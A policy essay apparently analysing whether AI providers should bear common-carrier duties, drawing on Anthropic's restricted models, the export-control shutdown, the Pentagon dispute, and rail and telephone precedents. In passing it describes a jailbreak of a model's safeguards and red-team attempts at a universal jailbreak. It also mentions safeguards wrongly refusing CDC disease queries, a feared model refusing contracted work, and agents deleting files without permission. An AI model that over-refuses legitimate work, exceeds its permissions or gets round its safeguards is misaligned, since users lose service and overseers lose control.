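A week later Anthropic offered its next model in two versions. Anyone could buy Claude Fable 5, but only Glasswing partners could use Claude Mythos 5 at first. Fable's extra safeguards are separate AI systems that check each request. If they detect hacking, biology, chemistry or an attempt to copy the model, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice. Mythos 5 came without the hacking safeguards, and Anthropic planned a similar arrangement for selected biologists.

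The split is a better compromise than withholding the whole model. Anthropic reported that the safeguards activated in fewer than 5 percent of sessions, so most customers lost little. But the safeguards affect some customers much more than others. A travel company might never notice them, while a biologist would get the weaker model for most of a day's work.

The timing also shows how much outsiders have to take on trust. On June 2 Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards good enough for a general release. On June 9 it released Fable and called the model's safeguards robust enough. Its evidence included more than 1,000 hours of attempts by outside testers, none of whom found a universal jailbreak, but the UK institute had made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic decided whether the safeguards were good enough, and it had a commercial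 interest in deciding that they were.

### The antitrust argument

Singh, writing in the competition policy publication ProMarket soon after the April announcement, argues that Glasswing may break the Sherman Act's ban on agreements that restrain trade, because the partners act together. They share technical information and best practices, and the Justice Department's position is that exchanging information can be illegal even without price-fixing. They also have a powerful tool that their competitors lack, and a court might treat this as a joint refusal to deal. Courts condemn some such refusals without weighing any benefits.

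Singh's main concern is the head start partners get. Google can use the model to secure its browser while smaller rivals can't. CrowdStrike, a large security company, is a partner, but many smaller ones are not. OpenAI, Meta and Oracle were also missing from the initial group, and Singh could not find out how Anthropic had decided which companies run critical infrastructure.

Singh also suspects that the claims of danger may be partly marketing. OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019 as possibly too dangerous, but the large-scale harm it feared did not follow the model's release. The comparison is weak for Mythos Preview, because a government institute tested that model and watched it take over a network.

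The Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University, has a good reply to the legal argument. It argues that courts should normally weigh the benefits of joint safety testing against its harms, and that some of this cooperation should have a safe harbor from antitrust claims. Telling another company about a flaw in shared software is also quite different from telling it next month's prices.

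The claim of a joint refusal depends on who decides which companies to exclude. Associated Press members could vote to keep out their own competitors. If Anthropic alone picks the Glasswing partners, it is closer to an ordinary company choosing its customers. But Anthropic says the June expansion followed weeks of close collaboration with existing partners, and Singh's case would be much stronger if a partner helped decide whether its competitor got in.

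Even if the arrangement is legal, it gives participants a head start that the release of Fable did not end. A small browser company can buy Fable, but when it tries to attack its own browser, the safeguards send its requests to a weaker model. Anthropic sells a tool that scans code for flaws, but the tool ran on Opus 4.8 when Anthropic announced the June expansion. The disadvantage is smallest for open-source software, because a repair to a shared library protects everyone who uses it. It is largest in the security business, where CrowdStrike can offer its clients the results of a model that a competitor can't use.

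Singh proposes a modest remedy, a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies that ask whether it would challenge their plan. The department issued several quickly for medical suppliers during the COVID-19 pandemic. A letter for Glasswing could limit what the partners share and how long they have exclusive access, and specify whether they may use the model to improve their products as well as secure them. The department would need technical help to judge whether the danger justifies the secrecy. The simplest addition would be to publish the admission requirements and accept any security company that meets them.

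### Who may defend itself

Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organizations will need the most advanced cyber tools. After the June expansion, about 200 had Mythos Preview, which is at most roughly one in a thousand.

Nationality affected who got access. The June group came from countries friendly to the United States, including France, India, Japan and South Korea, according to a Financial Times report quoted in Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*. The 14 countries it names include none in Africa or Latin America, though the list is incomplete. A bank in Kenya still benefits when Microsoft or Cisco repairs a product it uses, but it gets no help with software its own staff wrote.

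Governments had little say over these choices in April. *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, an analysis by the law firm CMS, explains that California requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks but largely lets them decide whether to release a model, and caps fines at $1 million per violation. The EU's rules are stricter, but POLITICO reported that Anthropic's discussions had largely left the EU out. Both sets of rules deal with whether a model is safe enough to sell, so they don't help a hospital that wants a restricted model and can't get it.

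Somebody had to choose who got early access, and Anthropic's choices look sensible. It started with software that billions of people use and then added water and power. But a less scrupulous owner could offer early access to its investors and best customers and describe them as critical.

Restricting a model also becomes harder to justify as other developers catch up. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. Around the end of that month, Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* reported that two security evaluations had found Chinese systems level with the best American ones on cybersecurity. Once attackers can download a comparable model, a restriction mostly affects defenders who obey the rules. Restrictions should therefore expire, or at least the owner should have to justify them again by a set date.

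### When one switch turns off everything

The table shows how often access to Anthropic's strongest models changed in three months.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Mythos Preview | About 50 organizations |
| June 2 | Mythos Preview | About 150 more |
| June 9 | Fable 5 | Anyone |
| June 9 | Mythos 5 | Glasswing partners |
| June 12 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Nobody |
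| June 26 | Mythos 5 | A small group of cyber defenders |
| July 1 | Fable 5 | Anyone |

The shutdown began when Anthropic received an export control directive at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. The directive barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, whether they were inside or outside the United States. Fried explains in *Who Governs the Machine?*, a report for the Hudson Institute, that Anthropic could not sort its customers by nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone.

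According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking Fable to read a particular program's code and fix any flaws. A defender would make the same request. Anthropic said the flaws found this way were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too.

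That is one side's account, and how the dispute ended does not settle who was right. The government let a few defenders back into Mythos 5 after two weeks (Fortune, 2026), then withdrew the controls on June 30. The Commerce Department said it had evaluated the risk that the models would fall into the wrong hands, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively. Anthropic may have agreed because the danger was real, or only because it wanted its product back. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the result as a fragile truce.

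Suppose the small travel company had built its booking agent on Fable 5. On Friday evening it would have had to switch to Opus 4.8, which stayed available, or stop taking bookings. Even a slightly weaker model can fail far more often on a 20-step task. The company could pay to keep a second provider ready, which would protect it well against one provider's mistake but less well against a government that can write to both providers. The White House soon asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of its new model GPT-5.6, and OpenAI agreed to release it in stages.

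Smaller errors spread the same way. In 2025 the safeguards on the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had good reason to ask about diseases. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. A small clinic with the same problem might have waited longer for an answer.

### What governments gain

A government can stop people from using a closed model by writing to its owner, but to stop them from using an open-weight model, it has to find everyone with a copy. This makes closed control an advantage if the model is dangerous, and any government that takes the UK institute's results seriously should want some way to stop a reckless release.

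The danger is that a government will use the same switch for other purposes. Fried recounts that the order shocked Europe, where a French government advisory council called it "the materialization of the kill switch". European companies had treated American models as an ordinary commercial service. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls and tells companies to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality. Such checks would let a provider obey a similar order without cutting off Americans, but all its users would have to prove their citizenship.

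Anthropic wants the government to have the power to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Several investors and executives similarly told Axios that they could live with rules but not with case-by-case decisions. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, went further and warned that restricting American models would undermine the country's strategy for beating its rivals. His objection is stronger against a long restriction than against a short one with a clear test for ending it.

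### The Pentagon dispute

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was over the limits a provider writes into its contracts. In July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year defense agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. That fall the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance when they wrote existing laws.

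The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed. On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would label the company a supply chain risk and bar it from working with the Pentagon, its contractors or any other agency, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in the national interest, to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth applied the label under two laws.

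The courts have split over the two designations. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. She also blocked the government-wide ban and the order that defense contractors stop dealing with the company. On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The Pentagon may therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar it from defense work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse wrote on November 20 that the court would probably grant the request, because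 it had reversed three major rulings in the executive's favor since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

The two courts disagreed about Anthropic's control over Claude. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot access the Pentagon's copy of Claude, see how the military uses it, or enforce the limits on that use by technical means. The appeals court accepted the Pentagon's fear that an overly constrained model might shut down during an operation, or that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work that its contract allowed. The courts can both be right, because Anthropic still trains each new version of Claude even though it can't control the Pentagon's copy remotely. But the government conceded in Lin's court that Claude is no riskier than any other model whose inner workings its users can't inspect.

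The Pentagon's defenders have a fair point about reliability. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a supplier of critical technology creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses. Fried adds that an operation might comply with one provider's terms and break another's. These are good reasons for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, which Lin agreed it could do, but much weaker reasons to stop defense contractors from using Claude for work unrelated to the military.

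The dispute also suggests that having several providers does not by itself protect any of them from government pressure. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns, so competition made it easier for him to insist. Anthropic says the label has cost it billions of dollars in business, and a smaller company might have signed.

A common carrier duty would not have solved either problem. A strict duty to serve every lawful customer would have given the Pentagon much of what it demanded, because Anthropic could not have refused a legal use on principle. A well-drafted duty would need to allow some refusals, on grounds that an outsider can check. No duty on Anthropic would have kept Fable online in June, because a valid federal order would override it. Customers would need a separate law limiting the government, for example by requiring it to give reasons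 for a shutdown and justify them to a judge within days.

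## Can a firm with a duty to serve still refuse dangerous users?

A firm with a duty to serve can still refuse dangerous users, but older carriers did not make the final decision about what was dangerous. American railroads must carry chlorine because federal agencies, not railroads, decide whether it can travel safely. Telephone companies could keep harmful equipment off their lines, but regulators stopped them from banning harmless equipment. No American agency has written binding safety rules of that kind for AI agents. A duty to serve them would therefore need its own way to tell whether a firm refused a user for safety or used safety as a pretext for a commercial motive.

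### Chlorine by rail

In 2009 the chemical company US Magnesium wanted Union Pacific to carry chlorine from Utah to Louisiana and Texas. The trips would average 1,900 miles and cross two areas the government classed as high-threat (Surface Transportation Board, 2009). Union Pacific declined to quote a price, arguing that the buyers could get chlorine from closer plants.

Union Pacific had a reasonable safety argument for asking to decline long-distance chlorine shipments. Shorter trips mean fewer chances of a wreck, and in 2005 chlorine from a train wreck killed nine people in Graniteville, South Carolina. The railroad also had no chlorine business of its own to protect. But the Transportation Department and the Transportation Security Administration, which regulated the safety of these shipments, both opposed the request, and only one other railroad supported it, according to Watson's *Shippers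 Oppose Petition By Union Pacific Seeking STB Permission to Decline Hazmat*. The Surface Transportation Board ruled that Union Pacific had to provide rates and service (Bulk Transporter's *NACD hails ruling affirming railroad's hazmat obligation* (2009)). It reasoned that when agencies have written comprehensive safety rules for a cargo, a railroad that refuses to carry it is substituting its own judgment for theirs.

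In 2011, James Riffin and a partner applied to operate about 800 feet of track in New Jersey as a new railroad that would carry anything except cargo that is toxic to breathe. They said insurance would cost too much and the track's owner feared being liable. The Surface Transportation Board rejected the application, and the D.C. Circuit agreed in *Riffin v. Surface Transportation Board* (2013) that hardship did not excuse them from the duty to carry such cargo. The court accepted that comprehensive safety rules make a request to ship presumptively reasonable, and that letting new railroads choose their cargo would leave gaps in the national network. A railroad can get out of the duty only by giving up service on a line or declaring an embargo, which is a temporary halt.

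According to the International Center for Law & Economics (2025), railroads may tailor how they carry a cargo but may not flatly refuse to carry it without good cause.

Safety rules do not settle who pays for an accident. Union Pacific's terms, as the Surface Transportation Board described them, required shippers of toxic cargo to cover every liability not caused by the railroad's own fault. In 2013 the Board declined to approve those terms, finding them too broad and poorly supported. That left the railroad potentially liable for accidents that were not its fault. The Association of American Railroads objects in its *Hazmat Common Carrier Obligation Fact Sheet* (2023) that regulated prices do not cover the full cost of this risk.

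A carrier can charge much more for dangerous cargo, though. In a 2010 case about chlorine shipments to two Arizona towns, the Surface Transportation Board found Union Pacific's rates too high but let it charge about three and a half times its variable costs. If a carload's variable costs, such as fuel and labor, were $5,000, the railroad could charge about $17,800.

A model provider that had to serve a risky customer could reasonably ask for a higher price or proof of insurance. It should not be allowed to require a small company to cover unlimited losses, because few small companies could agree to that.

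### Harm to the telephone network

AT&T barred customers from attaching anything to their telephones that the telephone company had not supplied. Hush-A-Phone sold a cup that snapped onto the telephone to keep people nearby from overhearing the caller. More than 125,000 had gone into use. AT&T warned sellers and users that the cup broke its terms, and in December 1948 Hush-A-Phone complained to the FCC. The FCC upheld the ban seven years later, four years after hearing final arguments.

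AT&T claimed that the clumsy Hush-a-Phone cup would leave telephones off the hook, which the FCC called "largely conjectural". The FCC based its decision instead on a loss of clarity, because the cup could make the user's voice up to 13 decibels fainter at the other end. In *Hush-a-phone Corporation v. United States of America* (1956), the D.C. Circuit pointed out that a hand cupped around the mouthpiece had much the same effect and that only the two people on the call would notice. The court overturned the FCC's decision, holding that subscribers may use their telephones in ways that are "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental". It also thought it unfair that AT&T could sell its own devices until the FCC stopped it, while a competitor had to wait for the FCC's permission.

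AT&T then interpreted its revised terms as banning the Carterfone, a cradle that connected a telephone call to a two-way radio. It argued that it needed absolute control over every part of the network it was responsible for, and that outside manufacturers would resist improvements that made their products obsolete. In *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* (1968), the FCC found no adequate evidence for these claims. It struck down the ban because it covered both harmless and harmful devices, and because AT&T approved its own connecting devices. An FCC hearing examiner had excused the earlier refusals because the telephone companies had not known the Carterfone was harmless. The commissioners disagreed because the companies had banned it without regard to its effects. They left the companies free to bar equipment that actually caused harm and to set reasonable standards.

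AT&T responded with new terms that let customers connect their own equipment only through a protective device supplied by the telephone company. The terms also required the company to supply whatever sent the dialling signals, which the FCC noted included the ordinary dial telephone. By 1974 there were nearly a hundred kinds of protective device, and by July 1978 customers were using 1.16 million of them, according to History of Computer Communications' *The FCC, Jurisdictional Disputes and Direct Connection of CPE*.

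*A Technical Analysis of the Common Carrier/User Interconnections Area* (1970), a National Academy of Sciences report by a panel that included executives from AT&T and Bell Laboratories, concluded that uncontrolled connection to the network would do damage. For example, the panel warned that badly designed or maintained equipment running on household current could put harmful voltages on the network. It also concluded that either AT&T's devices or a properly enforced certification program could prevent the damage.

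In 1973 state regulators studied 1,523 cases of trouble with customers' own equipment and concluded that the equipment had harmed service. Five weeks later the FCC reviewed the data and found no statistically meaningful difference between that equipment and the telephone companies' own. A list of faults shows little unless we also know how many devices worked and how often AT&T's equipment failed.

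Outside manufacturers were not always right either. Phonemate's answering machine, which ran on four batteries, could harm the network under some conditions, although the FCC had assumed it could not. AT&T agreed to supply a protective circuit for Phonemate to build into every machine, which solved the problem without keeping the product off the market.

The FCC adopted certification in 1975. Manufacturers could register a model that met published technical standards, and customers could then plug it in without AT&T's device. The standards also covered the telephone companies' new equipment, but the FCC exempted most of what they already had in use. The companies and several state regulators sued, arguing in part that customers would stop renting telephones and that household bills would rise. By then, much of the companies' argument was about revenue. The Fourth Circuit upheld the program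 over one dissent in *North Carolina Utilities Commission v. Federal Communications Commission* (1977).

Under an FCC rule reprinted on ManualsLib, a telephone company could disconnect harmful equipment without notice if a warning was impracticable. It then had to tell the customer promptly, allow a chance to fix the fault, and explain how to complain to the FCC.

### Managing a network or favouring a product

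The FCC's 2015 net neutrality order made a similar allowance for internet providers. A provider could slow or block traffic as reasonable network management if its main reason was technical and the measure was tailored to a legitimate purpose, such as relieving congestion. Business reasons did not count, and the exception did not let providers sell priority.

The FCC had tested such a claim before that order, in a case against Comcast. In 2007 Comcast, which also sold cable television, was interrupting uploads by customers who used BitTorrent, a file-sharing program that can carry video. Comcast said it was managing congestion. In 2008 the FCC found that Comcast interfered even when and where there was no congestion, and that it left alone customers who used just as much capacity in other ways. Comcast could have slowed the heaviest users whatever program they ran, and it soon switched to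 a system like that. In 2010 a court overturned the 2008 order because the FCC lacked authority, without rejecting its factual findings.

### Six conditions for a safety refusal

These disputes suggest six conditions that an owner of agent infrastructure should meet when it refuses someone for safety reasons.

| Condition | Where it comes from | What the owner would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | The FCC's technical standards for telephones | State the grounds for refusal before refusing anyone |
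| Evidence | Hush-A-Phone and Carterfone | Show a likely harm to others, not only a possible one |
| Equal application | Certification of AT&T's own new equipment | Test its own agent the same way and publish the result |
| No narrower measure | Phonemate and Comcast | Try a cap, monitoring or a safer version before a ban |
| Independent review | Union Pacific's chlorine | Let an outsider overrule the refusal |
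| A deadline | Hush-A-Phone's long wait | Give reasons at once, get a ruling within weeks, and justify a lasting restriction again on a set date |

Equal application is the most revealing condition, because a real danger does not depend on who sells the agent. It also avoids arguments about motive. An owner can have both safety and commercial reasons, as Anthropic may have had when it restricted Fable's help with AI research, and an outsider can compare two test results more easily than it can determine an executive's motives. An owner could still tailor the criteria to its own product, as Google might for Android assistants, so an independent reviewer would need the power to reject the criteria as well as the way the owner applied them.

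The owner should have to prove that a refusal is justified, since it holds the logs and test results. Otherwise a rival would have to prove that its agent is safe without knowing what the owner fears. Appeals like those in the AI AGENT Act would help only if they were fast.

### Four requests

Suppose a model provider that sells its own coding agent refuses access to a start-up with a competing one, because the start-up's agent deleted files without permission in 2 of 1,000 test sessions. The provider's own agent did so in 3 of 1,000. The refusal fails because the provider doesn't hold its own agent to the same standard, and the difference between the two rates is too small to show that either agent is safer. If the provider is really worried about copying, it should say so and address that in its contract.

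Another customer offers to prepay for a huge number of requests to a model with its hacking safeguards removed, but won't give a name. The provider should refuse. It has no evidence about this buyer, but needs none if outside tests have shown that the model can break into networks and the provider's published rules require customers to identify themselves. Instead of refusing all service, it can offer the ordinary version with safeguards. The provider should also know which of its own staff and agents use the unrestricted model, and for what. If it refused a security company that gave its name and met every published requirement, the company would have a strong complaint, which it would not have had under Project Glasswing.

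An online marketplace wants to bar a booking agent because customers dispute too many of its purchases. The marketplace's published limit is 1 percent, which its own agent meets, and the outside agent has had 12 disputes in 1,000 purchases. That evidence is enough to act on, but a complete ban is more than is necessary. The marketplace could cap each purchase at $100 and ask the customer to confirm it, then bar the agent if the dispute rate has not fallen in 30 days.

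The same limit would be unfair to a new agent with only 100 purchases. Even if its true dispute rate were 0.5 percent, well within the limit, it would have about a 9 percent chance of two or more disputes, which would put it over. The marketplace should keep the cap in place and wait for more purchases before applying the limit.

The last request comes from a foreign company under US sanctions. The provider must refuse, because a duty to serve does not override sanctions law. The government has published the criteria and decided whom they cover, so the provider only has to judge whether the customer is the company on the list. Names can match by mistake, so the provider should explain the refusal and quickly correct any error. It also should not refuse more customers than the law requires. If the sanctions cover one company, turning away every customer from the same country would be the provider's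 own choice, and that refusal would have to meet all six conditions.

### Where agents differ from freight and telephones

An agency can write rules for chlorine because chlorine is the same substance in every tank car. A request to a general-purpose model is harder to classify, because a defender and an attacker may both ask it to find the flaws in a program. Even telephone equipment was easier to judge, since an engineer could measure its voltage. Model providers therefore need to know something about the customer as well as the request. This makes identity checks easier to justify, though honest customers lose some privacy.

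AI's variety also gives a provider a good reason to limit what it sells. The Board refused to let Riffin choose his cargo because one railroad's refusal could interrupt a route across the country. A model provider that sells no hacking tools to anyone causes no such interruption, as long as customers can look elsewhere. It should be free to leave a dangerous capability out of its service, but once it sells that capability, it should not reserve it for favored customers.

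The FCC's timetable is too slow for AI agents. Nine years passed between Carterfone and the ruling that upheld certification, while a leading AI model may last only one. A registered telephone also changed little after it left the factory, whereas an agent can behave differently after its developer switches models. It would be better to certify the developer's controls, such as spending limits and the ability to stop the agent, and to rerun automatic tests after each major update. Telephone companies could revise their standards as the network improved, and owners of AI infrastructure need the same freedom, with notice to the developers who will have to adapt.

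The hardest difference between telephone service and AI is that some harm from AI cannot be undone. A telephone company could unplug a faulty device and repair the line, but a hospital cannot retrieve patient records after a thief has published them. The Supreme Court of California interpreted Carterfone to mean that a telephone company had to show actual or probable harm to the network. That standard is too strict for the most dangerous AI capabilities. Suppose a customer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of using a model for an attack that costs hospitals $500 million. Harm is improbable, but the expected loss is $500,000, probably far more than the customer would pay in fees.

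A provider could abuse this reasoning by imagining a tiny chance of catastrophe whenever a rival applied for service. The lower standard of proof should therefore cover only capabilities that an outside evaluator has demonstrated, as the UK's AI Security Institute did for hacking. In those cases the provider could refuse first and defend the decision afterwards, much as a telephone company could disconnect a dangerous device. For ordinary coding or travel booking, it should have to serve the customer until it has evidence of a problem.

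Chlorine can also do irreversible harm, but railroads must carry it, under detailed rules on matters such as tank car design and routes. If an agency wrote binding rules for a dangerous AI capability, covering who may use it and what records they must keep, a provider would have a much weaker case for refusing a customer who followed them.

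## Would the duties survive in US courts, and who would enforce them?

US courts would probably uphold a law that made owners of agent infrastructure serve competitors on equal terms, as long as it covered firms that already sell to the public, but they would probably strike down one that dictated what a provider's model must say. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, looks like the best enforcer, though Congress could accidentally remove some AI firms from its authority by calling them common carriers.

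The first obstacle is the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict or compel speech. Railroads that hauled coal had little use for it, but owners of machines that carry or produce words can invoke it.

### Making a company carry other people's speech

In 1992 Congress required cable television companies to carry local broadcast stations on up to a third of their channels. In *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994), the Supreme Court agreed with the companies that choosing channels is a form of speech. But because the rule applied regardless of what the stations broadcast, the Court used intermediate scrutiny, which required the government to show that the law served an important goal unrelated to suppressing speech and did not burden much more speech than necessary. The Court upheld the law in 1997 by five votes to four, partly because 94.5 percent of cable systems had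 dropped no programming to comply. It also relied on the cable owner's control of the wire into each subscriber's home.

The law upheld in *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006) is closer to a nondiscrimination rule. It cut off federal money to universities whose law schools gave military recruiters worse access than other employers. The schools objected because the military then excluded openly gay people. The Court ruled unanimously for the government because the law regulated what the schools did, not what they said. The schools could still criticize the military, and students would understand that hosting its recruiters did not mean endorsing it.

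In 2021 Justice Thomas, writing only for himself in *Biden v. Knight*, suggested going further. The case concerned Donald Trump's blocking of critics on Twitter and had become moot. Thomas thought some digital platforms might be "sufficiently akin to common carriers" for legislators to regulate them that way. Florida and Texas passed laws that year to limit social media companies' power to remove users or their posts, and defended the laws on this ground.

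Two appeals courts disagreed about those laws, and in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Supreme Court sent both cases back for a fuller analysis. The majority said that a company creates its own expressive product when it selects and arranges posts for a feed, and that Texas could not interfere just to get a better balance of views. It contrasted curating a feed with transmitting direct messages, which may not involve such choices. The majority did not mention common carriage, and Justice Samuel Alito criticized the omission.

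Ray sees three ways courts could resolve the conflict. They could hold a common carrier to the First Amendment as if it were part of the government, let the duty to serve override its speech rights, or let its speech rights override the duty. He argues that a legislature can't settle the matter by labeling a company a carrier, because it could then strip any business of its rights. That seems right, so courts will look at what an AI company actually does.

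Market power may matter too. Brett Kavanaugh, now a Supreme Court justice, dissented when the D.C. Circuit declined to rehear its 2016 net neutrality ruling. He argued that the First Amendment bars such rules unless the government shows that the provider has market power. A duty that covered every seller of a model, however small, would be at more risk than one limited to owners that customers can't easily leave.

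### Is a model's answer speech?

Courts have not settled whether the First Amendment protects AI output as speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of a chatbot app over her 14-year-old son's suicide. The company compared its chatbots to characters in video games, which the First Amendment protects, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). Judge Anne Conway wrote in May 2025 that she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. The case settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her decision.

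A Georgia judge in effect took the opposite approach that same month. ChatGPT had falsely described a radio host as an embezzler, and the judge ruled for OpenAI under ordinary defamation law, which includes First Amendment protections. OpenAI is now invoking the First Amendment in a lawsuit by a widow who says ChatGPT helped the gunman who killed her husband at Florida State University, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

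Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, argues that AI output is speech, not conduct, and that the alternative is the government deciding which answers AI may give. For example, free speech advocate Becca Branum says in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* that without First Amendment protection, the government could order chatbots to recognize only two genders.

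*The Listener's First Amendment* (Dobson Santiago, 2026) argues that a chatbot's user has a right to receive its answers even if the chatbot has no rights. The analogy is to a 1965 case in which the Supreme Court let Americans challenge a limit on receiving foreign propaganda, although it was doubtful that the foreign governments that sent it had First Amendment rights. Dobson Santiago would still let the government regulate a chatbot's design, but admits that design is hard to separate from speech when the harmful part of the design is what the chatbot says.

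Access rules mostly avoid this difficulty. If answers aren't speech, the First Amendment gives a provider little basis for refusing to sell them to a rival. If they are speech, a rule about price, speed and who may buy still doesn't depend on their content, much as the cable law didn't depend on what stations broadcast.

### Where owners make editorial judgments

| Layer | What a duty to serve would require | Is the owner exercising editorial judgment? |
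|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Rent machines to a rival | No |
| Models | Sell a rival the same model | Not in choosing customers, but arguably in training the model's answers |
| Protocols and registries | Issue an ID to every agent that qualifies | No |
| Marketplaces | List a rival's tool | Somewhat in listing, more in ranking |
| Phone operating systems | Let an outside assistant use the same features | Not for features, somewhat for a curated app store |
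| Websites | Let a customer's agent buy | Not in making the sale, but in arranging the pages |
| Payment | Process an agent's purchase | No |

Amazon could argue that its personalized pages are an expressive product, which agents spoil by skipping most of them. But a newspaper's right to choose its front page doesn't let it make people read that page first.

Ranking is a harder case. In August 2026 a federal court in San Jose, ruling on a California social media law, treated a platform's blocking of speech as protected but its recommendations as unprotected, according to Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026), which criticizes the decision. *Moody* did leave open whether feeds that respond only to what users do are protected. A marketplace that ranks hotel tools by its own view of quality has a better claim to protection than such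 a feed, so a rule that it disclose paid placements is legally safer than one that dictates the order.

### A duty to sell is not a duty to answer

Suppose a provider trains its model to refuse to write attack ads about political candidates. A duty to sell access would give a rival's agent the same model with the same refusal. A law requiring the model to fulfill every lawful request would instead force the provider to produce text it had chosen not to produce, much like the newspapers that Florida required to print candidates' replies to criticism until the Supreme Court struck down that requirement in 1974. Users' right to receive answers wouldn't make such a law constitutional, because a right to hear a willing speaker doesn't oblige anyone to speak.

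A rule between these two could require a provider to give a rival's agent any answer it gives its own. I think this would probably survive, because the provider would still decide what to refuse and could comply by refusing both agents.

Judge Lin's August ruling against the Pentagon gives providers limited help here. According to Techdirt's *Pete Hegseth And His Department Of Unconstitutional Revenge Lose Again In California* (2026), the speech it protected was Anthropic's public stance on safeguards, so the ruling doesn't establish that Claude's own refusals are speech.

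### When the government would have to pay

The Fifth Amendment requires compensation when the government takes private property for public use. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that California had taken property by letting union organizers onto farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. The Court distinguished the farms from businesses open to the public. In 1987, the Court let the FCC cut the rent that cable companies paid for space on a utility's poles, from more than $6 a pole to $1.79, because the utility had chosen to rent the space out.

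A model provider or public cloud is like the utility because it already sells the service the law would require it to sell to rivals. Meta's private data centers are more like the farms, so a law that opened them to competitors would probably require compensating Meta. Price caps also can't be so low that they deny the owner a fair return. An equal treatment rule rarely raises that problem because the owner sets the price.

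Owners could also reasonably ask for protection from liability in return. *Bargaining for Free Speech* (Candeub, 2020) describes common carriage as a bargain in which firms accepted duties and received benefits, such as protection from certain lawsuits. The AI AGENT Act, Senator Mark Warner's bill on a right to delegate, includes no such bargain. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out that the bill does not settle who pays when an authenticated agent does something its user never authorized. If an agent misreads "a good hotel" and books a $900 room, a platform that had to admit the agent should not bear the loss, because the company that supplied the agent is in the best position to prevent the mistake.

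### How the label could backfire

The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices by most businesses, but its founding law exempts common carriers that are subject to the Communications Act or the old railroad law. In 2014 the FTC sued AT&T for slowing the phones of customers who had paid for unlimited data. AT&T argued that because it was a common carrier for telephone calls, the FTC had no authority over any of its business. Three Ninth Circuit judges agreed in 2016. The full court overturned that decision in 2018 and limited the exemption to the part of a business that acts as a common carrier.

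Even the narrower reading could hurt AI customers. Suppose Congress made model providers common carriers under the Communications Act, and one advertised its newest model but secretly answered a rival's API requests with an older one. The FTC could normally sue for deception. Under the common carrier exemption, it could still sue over the provider's chatbot subscriptions but not its API, so the rival would depend on the FCC to act. Congress can avoid this by putting the duty in a separate law that doesn't label providers common carriers, or by overriding the exemption.

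Warner's June discussion draft, the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), takes the second route for carriers under the Communications Act. But the FTC's founding law also exempts airlines and banks, and the override mentions neither. United might fall outside the bill anyway, because the bill's threshold is 50 million monthly customers or subscribers. United carries around 15 million passengers a month, although its loyalty program members might also count. Congress could assign enforcement against airlines to the Transportation Department, which already polices their unfair practices.

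### Choosing an enforcer

| Enforcer | Speed | Expertise | Risk of capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courts | Usually years, though injunctions can be quick | Generalist judges who rely on experts | Lowest |
| FTC | Months, if a law sets deadlines | Strong on deception and competition, weaker on networks | Political, since the president can fire its leaders |
| FCC | Days for MCI, seven years for Hush-A-Phone | Strong on interfaces and equal access | Political, plus long ties to the firms it regulates |
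| New agency | Years to set up | Could hire AI specialists | Highest, because it would depend on one industry |

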